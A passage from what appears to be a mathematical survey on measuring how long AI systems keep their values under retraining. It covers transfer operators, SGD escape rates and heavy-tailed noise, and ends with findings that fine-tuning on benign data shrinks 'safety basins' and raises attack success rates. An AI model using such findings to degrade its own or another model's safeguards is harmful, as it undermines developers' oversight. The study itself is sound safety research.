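The entries of $f$ sum to zero, so $f$ is the difference between two distributions, one over the firm and strained states and one entirely on the lost state. Any starting distribution equals the stationary one plus a multiple of $f$, plus a remainder that vanishes within a few rounds. Each round multiplies the $f$ part by 0.9984, so an imbalance between systems that have kept their values and systems that have lost them shrinks by only 0.16% per round.

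The imbalance can fade only when probability crosses between the positive and negative parts of $f$ and cancels. An eigenvalue close to 1 means that little cancels, so few systems cross. Froyland and Stancevic use this argument to justify putting the states where $f$ is positive or zero in one set and those where it is negative in the other, a method for which they cite a 1999 paper by Dellnitz and Junge. In the example, this method recovers the value-preserving set exactly, although the calculation used no information about values.

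*Discretization of transfer operators using a sparse hierarchical tensor basis* (2008) states an exact version. Let $\rho(A^+)$ be the probability that a system in the positive set is still there one round later, if the sizes of the entries of $f$ give its starting probabilities, and define $\rho(A^-)$ in the same way. Then

$$\rho(A^+) + \rho(A^-) = 1 + \lambda.$$

Here the two probabilities are 0.99942 and 0.99900, which add up to 1.99842. Neither can exceed 1, so when $\lambda$ is close to 1, both must be close to 1 as well, and the sets are almost invariant.

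A system with several long-lived sets has several eigenvalues close to 1. If no system could cross between strained and lost, the matrix would have the eigenvalue 1 twice, once for each isolated part. *Rare events, escape rates and quasistationarity* (Keller and Liverani, 2008) shows how a little crossing splits this double eigenvalue into 1 and another value just below it. In a fluid-flow example, *Estimating long term behavior of flows without trajectory integration* (2011) finds long-lived regions in the second, third and fourth eigenvectors. A self-modifying system might similarly have one long-lived set around its original goals and others around replacements. *Entropic transfer operators* notes that eigenvalues elsewhere on the complex unit circle indicate cycles, so a system that alternated between two sets of goals would have an eigenvalue near −1.

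The long-lived sets may have nothing to do with values. An agent that rewrites itself could stay with one programming language for thousands of rounds and then switch to another, which would also produce an eigenvalue close to 1. To check, a researcher would have to sample systems from each set and test their values. If nearly all the systems in one set passed and nearly all in the other failed, the boundary defined by the test would match the boundary between the long-lived sets. If half of each set passed, the escape rate from $A$ would mostly measure how often systems cross an arbitrary boundary.

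### Return and escape

An eigenvalue $\lambda$ corresponds to a timescale of $-1/\ln\lambda$ rounds. For 0.9984 this is about 630 rounds, yet the mean time until a firm system is first lost is still 1,650. The second eigenvalue gives the shorter figure because it combines escape with return:

$$1 - \lambda_2 = 0.00158 \approx 0.00061 + 0.00097.$$

The first term on the right is the escape rate, and the other is the rate of lasting return, which is slightly below 0.001 because one repaired system in 31 is lost again before it becomes firm. After 633 rounds, a system that started firm has a 24% chance of being in a lost state and a 32% chance of having been lost at some point. If developers repaired lost systems ten times as often, the timescale would fall to about 96 rounds, while the mean exit time would remain 1,650. Using the second eigenvalue to measure how long values last would therefore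 wrongly suggest that better repair makes them less durable.

To isolate the escape rate, we delete any probability that reaches the lost state. This leaves the matrix $Q$ from the previous section, whose leading eigenvalue is 0.99939. Mathematicians call such a system open and call the region where probability disappears a hole.

The closed system still gives an upper limit on the escape rate. Froyland and Stancevic had already proved that the rate of escape from the set where $f$ is positive is at most $-\ln\lambda$, and their 2011 paper extends this result to systems whose rules change from round to round. In the example, the limit is 0.00158 and the actual rate is 0.00061. A developer whose records contain both losses and repairs could use this limit without separating the two.

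The size of the hole does not determine the escape rate. Keller and Liverani study the map that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, with a hole of small length $\varepsilon$ around a point that returns to itself after $p$ steps. The leading eigenvalue is then approximately

$$1 - \varepsilon(1 - 2^{-p}),$$

whereas around a point that never returns it is approximately $1 - \varepsilon$. The same reasoning applies to tossing a coin until some pattern appears. Ten heads in a row and nine heads followed by a tail are equally likely in any ten tosses, with probability 1/1,024. But the escape rate is about 1/2,048 per toss for ten heads and 1/1,024 for the other pattern. Runs of ten heads come in clusters, since one more head completes another run at once, so the wait for the first cluster is longer. In the same way, two kinds of value failure could take up equal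 shares of a system's history and still have different escape rates, if one came in bursts and the other in isolated events.

### Estimating the operator from data

Ulam's method divides the state space into cells, starts many copies of the system in each one, and calculates the fraction that land in each cell after one step. *Dynamical systems and complex networks* (2024) describes this as projecting the transfer operator onto functions that are constant within each cell, which produces a transition matrix. *Ulam's method for Lasota-Yorke maps with holes* (2012) adapts the method to open systems by discarding the probability in the hole before each step.

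The cells introduce errors because, in the matrix, a system that has just entered a cell could be anywhere inside it. Probability can therefore spread across the space faster than any real system moves, and near the boundary of $A$ this numerical diffusion could look like escape. *Estimating long term behavior of flows without trajectory integration* reports that it changes the eigenvalues in one variant of the method, and *Chaotic fields out of equilibrium are observable independent* (2024) warns that Ulam's approximation is in general unstable. The number of cells is a greater obstacle, since three per axis in 100 dimensions makes about $5 \times 10^{47}$.

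Markov state models, which chemists developed for molecular simulations, place cells only where there is data. They group recorded snapshots into clusters, count the transitions between clusters over a chosen number of steps, and use the leading eigenvectors of the resulting transition matrix to merge the clusters into a few long-lived states. Deuflhard, Schütte and colleagues introduced an early form of this merging step in 2000. VAMPnets, a later variant, train a neural network to find slowly changing features instead of clustering snapshots by distance.

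These methods can fail in high dimensions. In *Detecting Metastable Basins in High Dimensions via Marginal Trajectory Distribution Discrimination*, Jones-McCormick (2026) added irrelevant noisy coordinates to two- and three-dimensional processes, bringing each to 100 dimensions, and scored each method from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect recovery of the long-lived sets. On two concentric rings, a Markov state model scored 0.92 in the original two dimensions and 0.22 in 100. On a helix, it scored close to zero with or without the added coordinates, but on a mixture of Gaussian clusters it scored 1.0 in 100 dimensions. Jones-McCormick suspects that ordinary distance is a misleading indicator of which states the system can easily reach.

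One of the tests used SGD on a problem with 200 parameters and two mirror-image solutions. The Markov state model scored 0.86, a VAMPnet 0.57, and Jones-McCormick's own method 0.88, though with much more variation between trials. That method runs many copies from each of two starting states and trains a classifier to tell the two groups of endpoints apart. If both starting states belong to the same long-lived set, the copies' distribution soon barely depends on where they started. Suppose a copy leaves its set with probability at most 0.01 during the run, and copies within a set come within 0.05 of the same distribution. The theorem then guarantees that even the best classifier is wrong at least 44.6% of the time when the starting states share a set, and at most 1% of the time when they do not. The method works even if no copy crosses between sets, but for the same reason it does not give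 an escape rate.

The results also depend on the choice of coordinates. For a small molecule, the method divided the states too finely when it used all 66 coordinates, but found two clear sets when it used only the two angles that govern the slow motion. A language model's weights might likewise keep a trace of their starting point for thousands of rounds after its goals had settled. This is a reason to build the transfer-operator model from measurements of values rather than from raw weights.

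Dynamic mode decomposition avoids cells altogether. It places successive measurements in the columns of a matrix $Z$, the same measurements one step later in $Z'$, and finds the matrix $U$ that best satisfies $Z' \approx UZ$ by least squares:

$$U = Z'Z^{\dagger},$$

where $Z^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $Z$. The eigenvalues of $U$ approximate those of the Koopman operator. An extended version adds nonlinear functions of the measurements, so that a linear fit can represent nonlinear motion.

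Such estimates cannot include events that are absent from the record. From several hundred rounds of the firm and strained chain without a loss, we could estimate the relaxation time but would learn very little about the exit time. The later discussion of study design covers how much data is needed to estimate the escape rate.

### Checking that coarse states are Markov

Merging states can destroy the Markov property, because the future may depend on which of the merged states the system is in. Lumpability is the condition that prevents this. A grouping into blocks $B_1, B_2, \dots$ is lumpable if, for every pair of blocks, the total probability

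$$\sum_{y \in B_j} P(x,y)$$

is the same for every state $x$ in $B_i$. Merging firm and strained into one "kept" state breaks the condition, since a firm system cannot be lost in the next round and a strained one can.

Real groupings are rarely lumpable exactly, so users of Markov state models have two standard checks for whether the error matters. Both use the lag, the number of rounds between the two observations that make up each counted transition. In the first check, a researcher estimates the matrix at several lags $\tau$ and computes the implied timescale from its second eigenvalue $\lambda_2(\tau)$:

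$$t(\tau) = -\frac{\tau}{\ln \lambda_2(\tau)}.$$

For a true Markov chain, $\lambda_2(\tau)$ is the one-round eigenvalue raised to the power $\tau$, so the timescale is the same at every lag. The table gives the timescales that a very long record of the three-state chain would produce under two groupings. The correct value is 633 rounds.

| Lag (rounds) | Kept or lost | Firm or not firm |
|---|---|---|
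| 1 | 615 | 21 |
| 10 | 627 | 61 |
| 100 | 632 | 325 |
| 1,000 | 633 | 578 |

The timescale estimated from the "kept or lost" grouping is nearly right at the shortest lags and soon levels off. The other grouping merges strained systems, which recover within a few rounds, with lost ones, which take about a thousand rounds to recover. Its estimated timescale is still rising at a lag of 1,000.

The second check, the Chapman–Kolmogorov test, compares predictions with observations. If the coarse states are Markov, raising the one-round matrix to the tenth power gives the correct probabilities for ten rounds. Under the "firm or not firm" grouping, the matrix power gives a firm system an 84% chance of being firm ten rounds later, but the true figure is 94%. Under "kept or lost", the predicted chance that a kept system is lost after ten rounds is 0.62%, and the true chance is 0.61%.

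The kept state works despite breaking the lumpability condition because, within a few rounds, it no longer matters whether a system inside it started firm or strained. Good coarse states must therefore be metastable themselves. A coarse state such as "passes the value test" would fail if it grouped agents with intact acceptance tests together with agents whose tests had weakened, and this difference lasted for hundreds of rounds. The two checks could detect the problem only if the record were long enough for the weakened agents to start failing the value test.

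### Operators and hidden Markov models fitted to training

Researchers have already fitted models of this kind to neural network training, though to study learning rather than values. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a system moves between a few unobserved states that produce noisy measurements. Fitting the model to raw weights would have required far too much data, so they reduced each saved copy of a network to 14 statistics, such as the average size of its weights. They trained 40 networks on each task, changing only the random seed. On modular addition, the networks took several routes through the hidden states, and those that took longer routes tended to learn more slowly. On CIFAR-100, a set of labelled images, all 40 networks followed the same route, but the routes diverged when the researchers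 removed two stabilising components from the network.

Language models show similar regularity. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs across five model sizes and found consistent phases of learning. It also found two outlier runs whose training loss spiked. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) fitted a single five-state model to runs that used the same text in different orders. The order changed how long the networks spent in each state but not the sequence of states.

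A shared sequence of phases suggests that a handful of states could describe training. It is weaker evidence for metastability, because a network that passes through each phase only once may never settle into a quasi-stationary distribution. Forty runs that each make a transition once also give only forty observations of it.

Koopman studies describe the motion within a phase in more detail. *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues, 2023) compares the eigenvalues of recorded weight trajectories to decide whether two networks learn in equivalent ways. One comparison used small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on a task where some networks generalise only long after memorising the training data. In the first 100 steps, the delayed and ordinary learners had almost identical test losses but different eigenvalues. The delayed learners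 had a pair with magnitude above 1, a sign of unstable motion. An operator can thus reveal a difference before the test loss does, which would be valuable if the difference concerned goals. But Redman and colleagues point out that for SGD the decomposition describes only average behaviour. If one run in a thousand lost its values, that average would barely change unless one of the observables registered the change directly.

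Some related work addresses different problems. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) and *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) both treat a network's successive layers as time steps, so their eigenvalues describe how information passes through one network, not how the network changes. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) finds collective patterns in recorded weight updates without fitting an operator, so it gives no eigenvalues for computing a rate. The review *Koopman operator theory* (2026) covers two applications to training, removing unneeded weights and recognising equivalent training procedures.

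The closest match to rounds of retraining is *Koopman Operator Identification of Model Parameter Trajectories for Temporal Domain Generalization (KOMET)* by Hoover, James and colleagues (2026). They retrained classifiers with only 17 or 27 parameters 400 times on slowly changing data, starting each time from the previous weights. An operator fitted to the first 300 rounds predicted the weights for the last 100, and the predicted networks averaged between 98% and 100% accuracy on six tasks. Networks frozen at round 299 averaged between 33% and 61%. Some individual weights were far from their predicted values, but groups of weights moved together in a way that preserved the networks' decisions. This is further evidence that behaviour can be more predictable than weights.

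The success depended on bounded motion. In five of the tasks the data repeated every 100 rounds, and Hoover and colleagues built that period into the model. In the sixth the data kept expanding, and the fitted operator had an eigenvalue of magnitude 1.944, so its predictions grew without limit until the researchers subtracted the trend. The three-class networks also needed weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. Without it, over 99% of the weights in the final layer drifted steadily and the predictions were no better than guessing. For the five repeating tasks, the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue, which measures how quickly the weights return to their regular cycle, was between 0.875 and 0.995. This is a relaxation rate, not an escape rate, because none of the networks left the cycle for good during the 400 rounds.

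## Escape by random noise in training

None of the networks in Hoover and colleagues' experiment left their cycle for good in 400 rounds, so the experiment gives little information about the escape rate. Chemists, who have the same difficulty with slow reactions, calculate the rate from the height of the energy barrier that the molecules must cross and the strength of the thermal noise that pushes them over it. A similar calculation works for neural network training, where the noise comes from the random choice of data.

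SGD changes the weights $x$ in small steps,

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - \eta\,\hat g_n,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\hat g_n$ is an estimate, from a small random batch of data, of the gradient of the training loss $f$. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so on average each step goes downhill. The error in the estimate acts as noise and sometimes moves the weights uphill. A valley, which mathematicians call a basin of attraction, is the set of weights from which noiseless descent leads to the same minimum. A long enough run of unlucky errors can carry the weights out of one valley and into another.

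The theory gives an escape rate per training step, and a round of retraining may contain 100,000 steps. If the weights escape with a small probability $k$ per step, the hazard in a round of $N$ steps is about $Nk$, as long as $Nk$ is well below one.

### The cheapest path uphill

In the 1970s, Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed a theory of such rare escapes. It gives every path a cost, which measures how much noise the weights need to follow it. If the noise in each direction is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the cost of a path $\gamma$ is

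$$S(\gamma) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\int |\dot\gamma + \nabla f(\gamma)|^2\,dt,$$

and the probability that the weights stay close to the path is roughly $e^{-S/\eta}$. Rolling straight downhill costs nothing, because then $\dot\gamma = -\nabla f$. To find the cost of climbing, rewrite the square as

$$|\dot\gamma + \nabla f|^2 = |\dot\gamma - \nabla f|^2 + 4\,\dot\gamma\cdot\nabla f.$$

The first term on the right is never negative, and the second integrates to four times the rise in loss. A path that climbs by $\Delta f$ therefore costs at least $2\Delta f/\sigma^2$. The cheapest one retraces the downhill route in reverse, which makes the first term zero. When the steps are small, nearly every escape goes over the lowest pass in the surrounding ridge, because a dearer route is exponentially less likely. The mean number of steps before escape is of order

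$$\bar\tau \approx e^{E/\eta}, \qquad E = \frac{2\Delta f}{\sigma^2}.$$

With $E = 1$, a step size of 0.1 gives an exit time of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 steps, and a step size of 0.05 gives $e^{20}$, or about 490 million. Halving the step size therefore squares the exit time. If each round lasts 100,000 steps, a network trained with the larger step size would probably escape during its first round, while one trained with the smaller step size would have a hazard of about 0.0002 per round and last about 4,900 rounds on average.

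This law gives only the exponent. The Eyring–Kramers formula adds the factor in front, as Lelièvre, Le Peutrec and Nectoux (2018), in *Exit event from a metastable state and Eyring-Kramers law*, explain for a continuous process at temperature $h$, which corresponds to $\eta\sigma^2$ in SGD. The rate of escape from a minimum $x_0$ over a pass $z$ is

$$k = \frac{|\lambda(z)|}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{\det H(x_0)}{|\det H(z)|}}\;e^{-2[f(z)-f(x_0)]/h}.$$

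Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and $\lambda(z)$ is its one negative eigenvalue at the pass. A sharply curved minimum with a broad pass is easier to leave than a wide minimum with a narrow pass of the same height. Uneven noise strengthens this effect in SGD, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026). Lelièvre and his co-authors also cite a proof that the exit time becomes exponentially distributed as the noise shrinks, so the hazard of escape becomes constant.

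### Tests of the exponential law

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, proved a version of the law for SGD itself, with its separate steps. They assume that the loss is smooth and grows without limit far from the origin, and that the points where its gradient is zero form a finite number of connected pieces. The noise must average to zero, act in every direction, and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Let $\bar\tau$ be the mean number of steps until SGD comes close to the lowest minimum. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, once the steps are small enough,

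$$e^{(E-\varepsilon)/\eta} \le \bar\tau \le e^{(E+\varepsilon)/\eta}.$$

The lower bound also requires the minimum to attract nearby weights strongly enough. In general, $E$ combines the difficulty of all the passes that SGD may have to cross on the way. Even a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ can leave a wide gap between the bounds. With $E = 1$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they run from 66 million steps to 3.6 billion.

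The theorem is about finding the best minimum, whereas value loss means leaving a good region. But the proofs in the appendix allow the target to be any group of those connected pieces, so similar bounds could apply to the time until training reaches weights with altered values.

To test the prediction, Azizian and colleagues ran SGD on a modified "three-hump camel" function of two variables, which has three valleys in a row. SGD started in the middle valley. The valley on one side held the lowest minimum, and the valley on the other was a dead end, though deeper than the middle one. They ran SGD 500 times at each step size, with Gaussian noise, until it came within 0.01 of the lowest minimum. The logarithm of the exit time rose linearly with $1/\eta$, as predicted. The best-fitting line had an $R^2$ of 0.99 (where 1 is a perfect fit), and a line with the slope fixed by the theory had an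 $R^2$ of 0.97.

The exit times formed two clusters, one for runs that went directly to the lowest minimum and one for runs that fell into the dead end first. The dead end determined the mean because runs took longest to leave it. If a value-preserving set contains several valleys, its mean exit time could likewise depend on the deepest valley that training is likely to visit, even if many systems leave the set much sooner.

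Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the law on a small linear neural network with 170 weights. They trapped it in a state where it had learned only one of two features in the data. Averaging over a larger batch reduces the noise, so the theory predicts that the logarithm of the escape time rises in proportion to $B/\eta$, where $B$ is the batch size and $\eta$ is the step size. They kept $B$ at 64 and timed escapes at five step sizes, with 50 runs each. The points fitted a straight line with an $R^2$ of 0.991.

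The slope of that line implies a barrier of $0.15 \pm 0.05$, but the loss rises by only about 0.003 along the lowest-loss path out of the trap. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute this fiftyfold gap to the curvature of the loss in the other directions. In the Eyring–Kramers formula, however, curvature affects the factor in front of the exponential, which would shift the line up or down without changing its slope. The gap therefore remains unexplained. The exponential law fitted well, but a prediction from the shape of the loss alone would have been badly wrong, even in a network this small.

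The noise can also change as training proceeds. For squared-error loss, *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) shows that the noise strength is proportional to the loss. The escape rate then follows a power law in the ratio between the loss at the pass and the loss at the minimum, so climbing from 0.01 to 0.02 is as hard as climbing from 1 to 2. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) has a related result for a two-layer network trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. When the loss $L$ is small, the chance that the next step takes it above a stability threshold is at most of order

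$$e^{-cB/(\eta L^{3/2})}$$

for some constant $c$. Reducing the loss to a quarter multiplies the exponent by eight. Both results suggest that noise is least dangerous when a network fits its training data almost perfectly. A new round with unfamiliar data would raise the loss, and the noise with it.

### Heavy-tailed noise

Gaussian noise makes very large errors practically impossible. An error of more than ten standard deviations has a probability of about $10^{-23}$. With heavy-tailed noise, the probability of an error larger than $x$ falls only as $x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the tail index. If $\alpha = 1.5$, an error ten times as large is only about 32 times as rare.

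One such error can throw the weights clear of a valley without any gradual climb. Nguyen, Şimşekli and colleagues (2019), in *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, applied earlier mathematical results on these jumps to SGD. In one dimension, if the valley extends a distance $a$ on each side of the minimum and the noise has amplitude $\varepsilon$, the mean exit time in continuous time is approximately

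$$\bar\tau \approx \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{a}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The height of the ridge does not appear in this formula. With $\alpha = 1.5$, doubling the width of the valley or halving the noise makes the exit time 2.8 times as long. Nguyen and colleagues' own theorem gives conditions on the step size under which SGD has nearly the same exit probabilities as the continuous process.

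Developers often prevent very large steps by gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient estimate longer than a chosen limit. *Weak-$L^\alpha$ Noise, Strong Guarantees* (2026) mentions its use in training the language models GPT-3 and LLaMA. Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021), in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise*, worked out its effect on escape. If no step can be longer than $b$, and the nearest edge of the valley is a distance $r$ from the minimum, then leaving takes at least

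$$J = \lceil r/b \rceil$$

jumps, where the brackets mean rounding up.

These jumps have to come close together, because the gradient pulls the weights back after each one. A jump big enough to matter has a probability of about $\eta^\alpha$ per step. The weights take about $1/\eta$ steps to roll back, so the chance of another big jump in that time is about $\eta^{\alpha-1}$. An escape needs one jump followed by $J-1$ more, each before the weights have rolled back, which gives a rate of

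$$\eta^{\alpha}\left(\eta^{\alpha-1}\right)^{J-1} = \eta^{\,1+J(\alpha-1)}.$$

Their theorem confirms this scaling in one dimension, apart from slowly varying factors. It also shows that the exit time, suitably rescaled, becomes exponentially distributed as $\eta$ shrinks, so the escape rate is constant here too. In their simulations, the average exit times over 20 runs followed the predicted power laws, though some runs had not left the valley by the limit of 50 million steps.

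The number of jumps needed to escape, $J$, changes only at certain values of the clipping bound. In one of their examples, the edges of a valley are 0.6 and 0.9 away from the minimum. With a bound of 0.5, two jumps are enough in either direction. Tightening the bound to 0.4 leaves $J$ at two, but two jumps can then cross only the nearer edge, so almost all escapes cross that edge. $J$ rises to three only when the bound falls below 0.3, and the exit time then grows by a further power of $1/\eta$.

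For a one-dimensional loss with several valleys, Wang, Oh and Rhee also proved that clipped SGD with heavy-tailed noise spends almost all its time in the widest valleys if the steps are small, the run is long and typical escapes connect all the valleys. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (Wang and Rhee, 2025) generalised this result to many dimensions and to noise whose scale in each direction depends on the current weights. *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (Wang and Rhee, 2026) extended the exit-time analysis to noise whose distribution can depend on the current weights in more general ways. In the limit of small steps, the escape time is independent of where the weights land, as it is for a system that starts from a quasi-stationary distribution. In many dimensions, $J$ equals $\lceil r/b\rceil$ if the gradient never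 pushes the weights away from the minimum within the valley, and otherwise $J$ can be smaller.

The table shows how much longer the weights stay in a valley when the step size falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The heavy-tailed rows use $\alpha = 1.5$.

| Type of noise | Increase in exit time |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, $E = 1$ | 22,000 times |
| Heavy-tailed, no clipping | 2.8 times |
| Heavy-tailed, three jumps needed | 5.7 times |
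| Heavy-tailed, ten jumps needed | 64 times |

These theorems apply to clipping that limits the length of the whole step, $\eta\hat g$. Ordinary clipping limits only the gradient estimate $\hat g$, so the longest possible step shrinks along with $\eta$ and the number of jumps needed to escape grows. Noise with a fixed limit has light tails, so exit times should again grow exponentially in $1/\eta$. Azizian and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case directly, because it requires unbiased noise, and clipping can bias the average step.

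### Which kind of noise real training has

Measurements on small language models suggest that Gaussian and heavy-tailed noise can be present in the same network. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) estimated tail indices for a model with 287 million parameters. The index was close to 2, the value for Gaussian noise, in the attention layers, which combine information from different words. In one group of matrices in the other layers, it was between about 1.18 and 1.27, which indicates very heavy tails. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) also found heavy tails in a small language model trained on web text, and the noise grew in proportion to the gradient. If these estimates are right and nothing clips the noise, most escapes at small step sizes would probably come from jumps in the heaviest-tailed weights, because the escape rate from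 jumps falls as a power law as the step size shrinks, while the rate from Gaussian noise falls exponentially.

Wang and Rhee (2025) acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how common heavy tails are and how to detect them. They also argue indirectly for heavy tails, on the grounds that SGD with Gaussian noise would take an astronomically long time to leave any valley, yet SGD finds wide minima within ordinary training runs. This argument depends on high ridges separating the valleys. Azizian and colleagues cite results showing that, under some conditions, sufficiently wide networks have no inferior local minima. In that case $E$ is zero, and SGD can reach the best minimum in less than exponential time even with light-tailed noise.

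The answer affects which safeguards would work. If the noise is Gaussian, a developer could use smaller steps, larger batches or training data that raises the barrier. Clipping also stops a single large jump, which a higher barrier does not.

### Extrapolating from small experiments

A developer who cannot wait for an escape at the normal step size could measure escapes at larger ones and extrapolate. Chemists do something similar with temperature accelerated dynamics. They simulate a molecule at a high temperature, record each exit, and convert its time to the low temperature with a formula that Lelièvre and his co-authors give:

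$$\tau_{\text{low}} = \tau_{\text{high}}\,\exp\!\left[2\left(\frac{1}{h_{\text{low}}}-\frac{1}{h_{\text{high}}}\right)\bigl(f(z)-f(x_0)\bigr)\right].$$

The predicted exit time depends exponentially on the barrier, so an error in the barrier can produce a much larger error in the prediction. Ersoy and Wiesner's barrier had a relative uncertainty of one third. The same uncertainty around $E = 1$ would put the predicted exit time at $\eta = 0.05$ anywhere from about 620,000 steps to 380 billion. With a power law, an error of 0.3 in the exponent changes the prediction by only a factor of two when the step size falls tenfold.

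It can also be hard to tell which law applies. Suppose the mean exit time is 148 steps at $\eta = 0.2$ and 22,000 at $\eta = 0.1$. An exponential law and a power law both fit these two numbers exactly, but at $\eta = 0.05$ the exponential law predicts 490 million steps and the power law predicts 3.3 million.

Another danger is that escapes at high noise may take a different route from escapes at low noise. Suppose a valley has a narrow low pass with an escape rate of $e^{-1/\eta}$ per step, and a high but very broad pass with a rate of $10^6 e^{-2/\eta}$. A factor as large as $10^6$ is plausible in a network with many weights, because the determinants in the Eyring–Kramers formula multiply the curvatures in every direction. At $\eta = 0.1$, 98% of escapes go over the high pass. A developer who extrapolated from those escapes would predict a mean exit time of 235 billion steps at $\eta = 0.05$.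 The true mean would be 484 million steps, because nearly all escapes would then go over the low pass. Temperature accelerated dynamics avoids this mistake by extrapolating each exit route separately and running long enough to find the low passes. Applying this method to values would mean recording how each system's goals changed as well as when.

### The loss barrier and the value boundary

All these results describe escape from a region defined by the training loss. The value-preserving set is defined by a test of goals, so its boundary may be somewhere else.

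Suppose first that the boundary runs partway up the side of a valley. For a region around a single minimum, with the loss rising outwards everywhere along its edge, Freidlin and Wentzell's theory gives

$$\lim_{h\to 0} h\ln\bar\tau = 2\left(\min_{\text{edge}} f - f(x_0)\right).$$

The exponent depends on the lowest loss on the edge of the chosen region, whether or not there is a pass there. If the pass has $E = 1$ but the value boundary is only halfway up to it, the mean exit time at $\eta = 0.05$ is about 22,000 steps instead of 490 million. The weights usually return soon after such an exit, so a margin around the value-preserving set would exclude most of these cases. But if training stopped before the weights returned, the developer would save and deploy a model with altered values.

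A flat valley floor is more troubling. Many networks have connected sets of weights with equally low loss, and Azizian and colleagues use a lemma that moving along such a set adds arbitrarily little to $E$. If the value boundary crosses the floor, $E$ is zero and the weights can wander across. A random walk with steps of length $s$ takes about $(D/s)^2$ steps to cover a distance $D$, or one million steps for $D = 1$ and $s = 0.001$. Halving the step length only quadruples that number. The wandering stops if the network fits every training example perfectly, because the gradient noise then vanishes.

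Such flat directions are likely wherever the training data does not test the values in question. For instance, if a company retrains a model only on repairing software bugs, a version that respects access permissions and one that ignores them could have the same loss. Adding examples about permissions would raise the loss of the version that ignores them and create a barrier. If $E$ came entirely from this barrier, doubling its height would square the exit time under unchanged Gaussian noise. Under heavy-tailed noise the added height would not matter, but the examples could still help by removing any minimum at which the model ignored permissions. If a jump then made the model ignore permissions, later steps would bring the weights back.

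The value-preserving set can also include more than one valley. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with all their connections, leaves its behaviour unchanged but can put its weights in a different valley. The mirror-image solutions in Jones-McCormick's test were a similar case. Counting every move between such valleys as a loss of values would greatly overestimate the escape rate.

Finally, the theory assumes that the loss function stays the same while noise pushes the weights around. A new round of training often brings new data or a new objective, which changes the loss function. The old weights may then no longer be near a minimum, and the average gradient can carry them across the value boundary even without noise.

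## How fine-tuning moves models out of safe regions of weight space

Experiments on language models show how far new training data can move the weights without noise. Before releasing a chat model, a developer normally trains it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Researchers call the result an aligned model. Many researchers have fine-tuned aligned models, which means training them further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. They then measured the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that a model complies with. If aligned models were metastable under fine-tuning, most updates would leave them in a region where they still refuse.

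### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of a safe region around a model's original weights, which they called a safety basin. They added random changes to the weights of several popular open models. Small changes hardly affected how often a model refused harmful requests, but beyond a certain distance refusals dropped sharply.

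A safety basin is defined by a test of behaviour rather than by the training loss, so there may be nothing pushing the weights back towards its middle. The barrier could be purely entropic in Lelièvre's sense, meaning that the weights stay inside only because there are few ways out.

To compare models, Peng and colleagues average the safety margin over many random changes. If $S$ is the attack success rate of a changed model, in percent, their score is

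$$\text{VISAGE} = \text{average of } (100 - S),$$

leaving out changed models with $S = 100$. The score can separate models that look alike on an ordinary test. Four models complied with between 0.19% and 2.5% of 520 harmful requests, which says little about how close each of them was to an edge.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, used the same score to study how fine-tuning affects the basin. Following Peng and colleagues, they describe its edge as a step at which safety suddenly collapses, but their measurements change more gradually. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, on 3,000 harmless examples chosen by the size of the gradient each produced.

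| Fine-tuning examples | VISAGE score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 2.1% |
| Moderate gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% |
| Random choice | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% |

The falling score means that the safe region around the fine-tuned weights was smaller. If that region had a single sharp edge, a model that crossed it would comply with nearly every harmful request, but the worst of the fine-tuned models complied with fewer than one in five. Each request could still have its own sharp edge, at a different place in weight space.

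Fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients also moved the aligned model's output probabilities closer to those of the pretrained model it came from. In a longer experiment that fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in sequence, gradient clipping reduced the average attack success rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%, while choosing examples with moderate gradients reduced it to 10.2%. If rare, very large steps had caused most of the damage, clipping should have helped more.

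### Random directions and the worst direction

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, found similar basins for other abilities. Pretraining creates a broad basin of basic capability, and later fine-tuning creates smaller ones inside it for skills such as mathematics, coding and safety. As the weights move in most random directions, benchmark scores stay almost constant until the edge of the basin, where they collapse. The scores collapse almost at once if the weights move in the worst direction.

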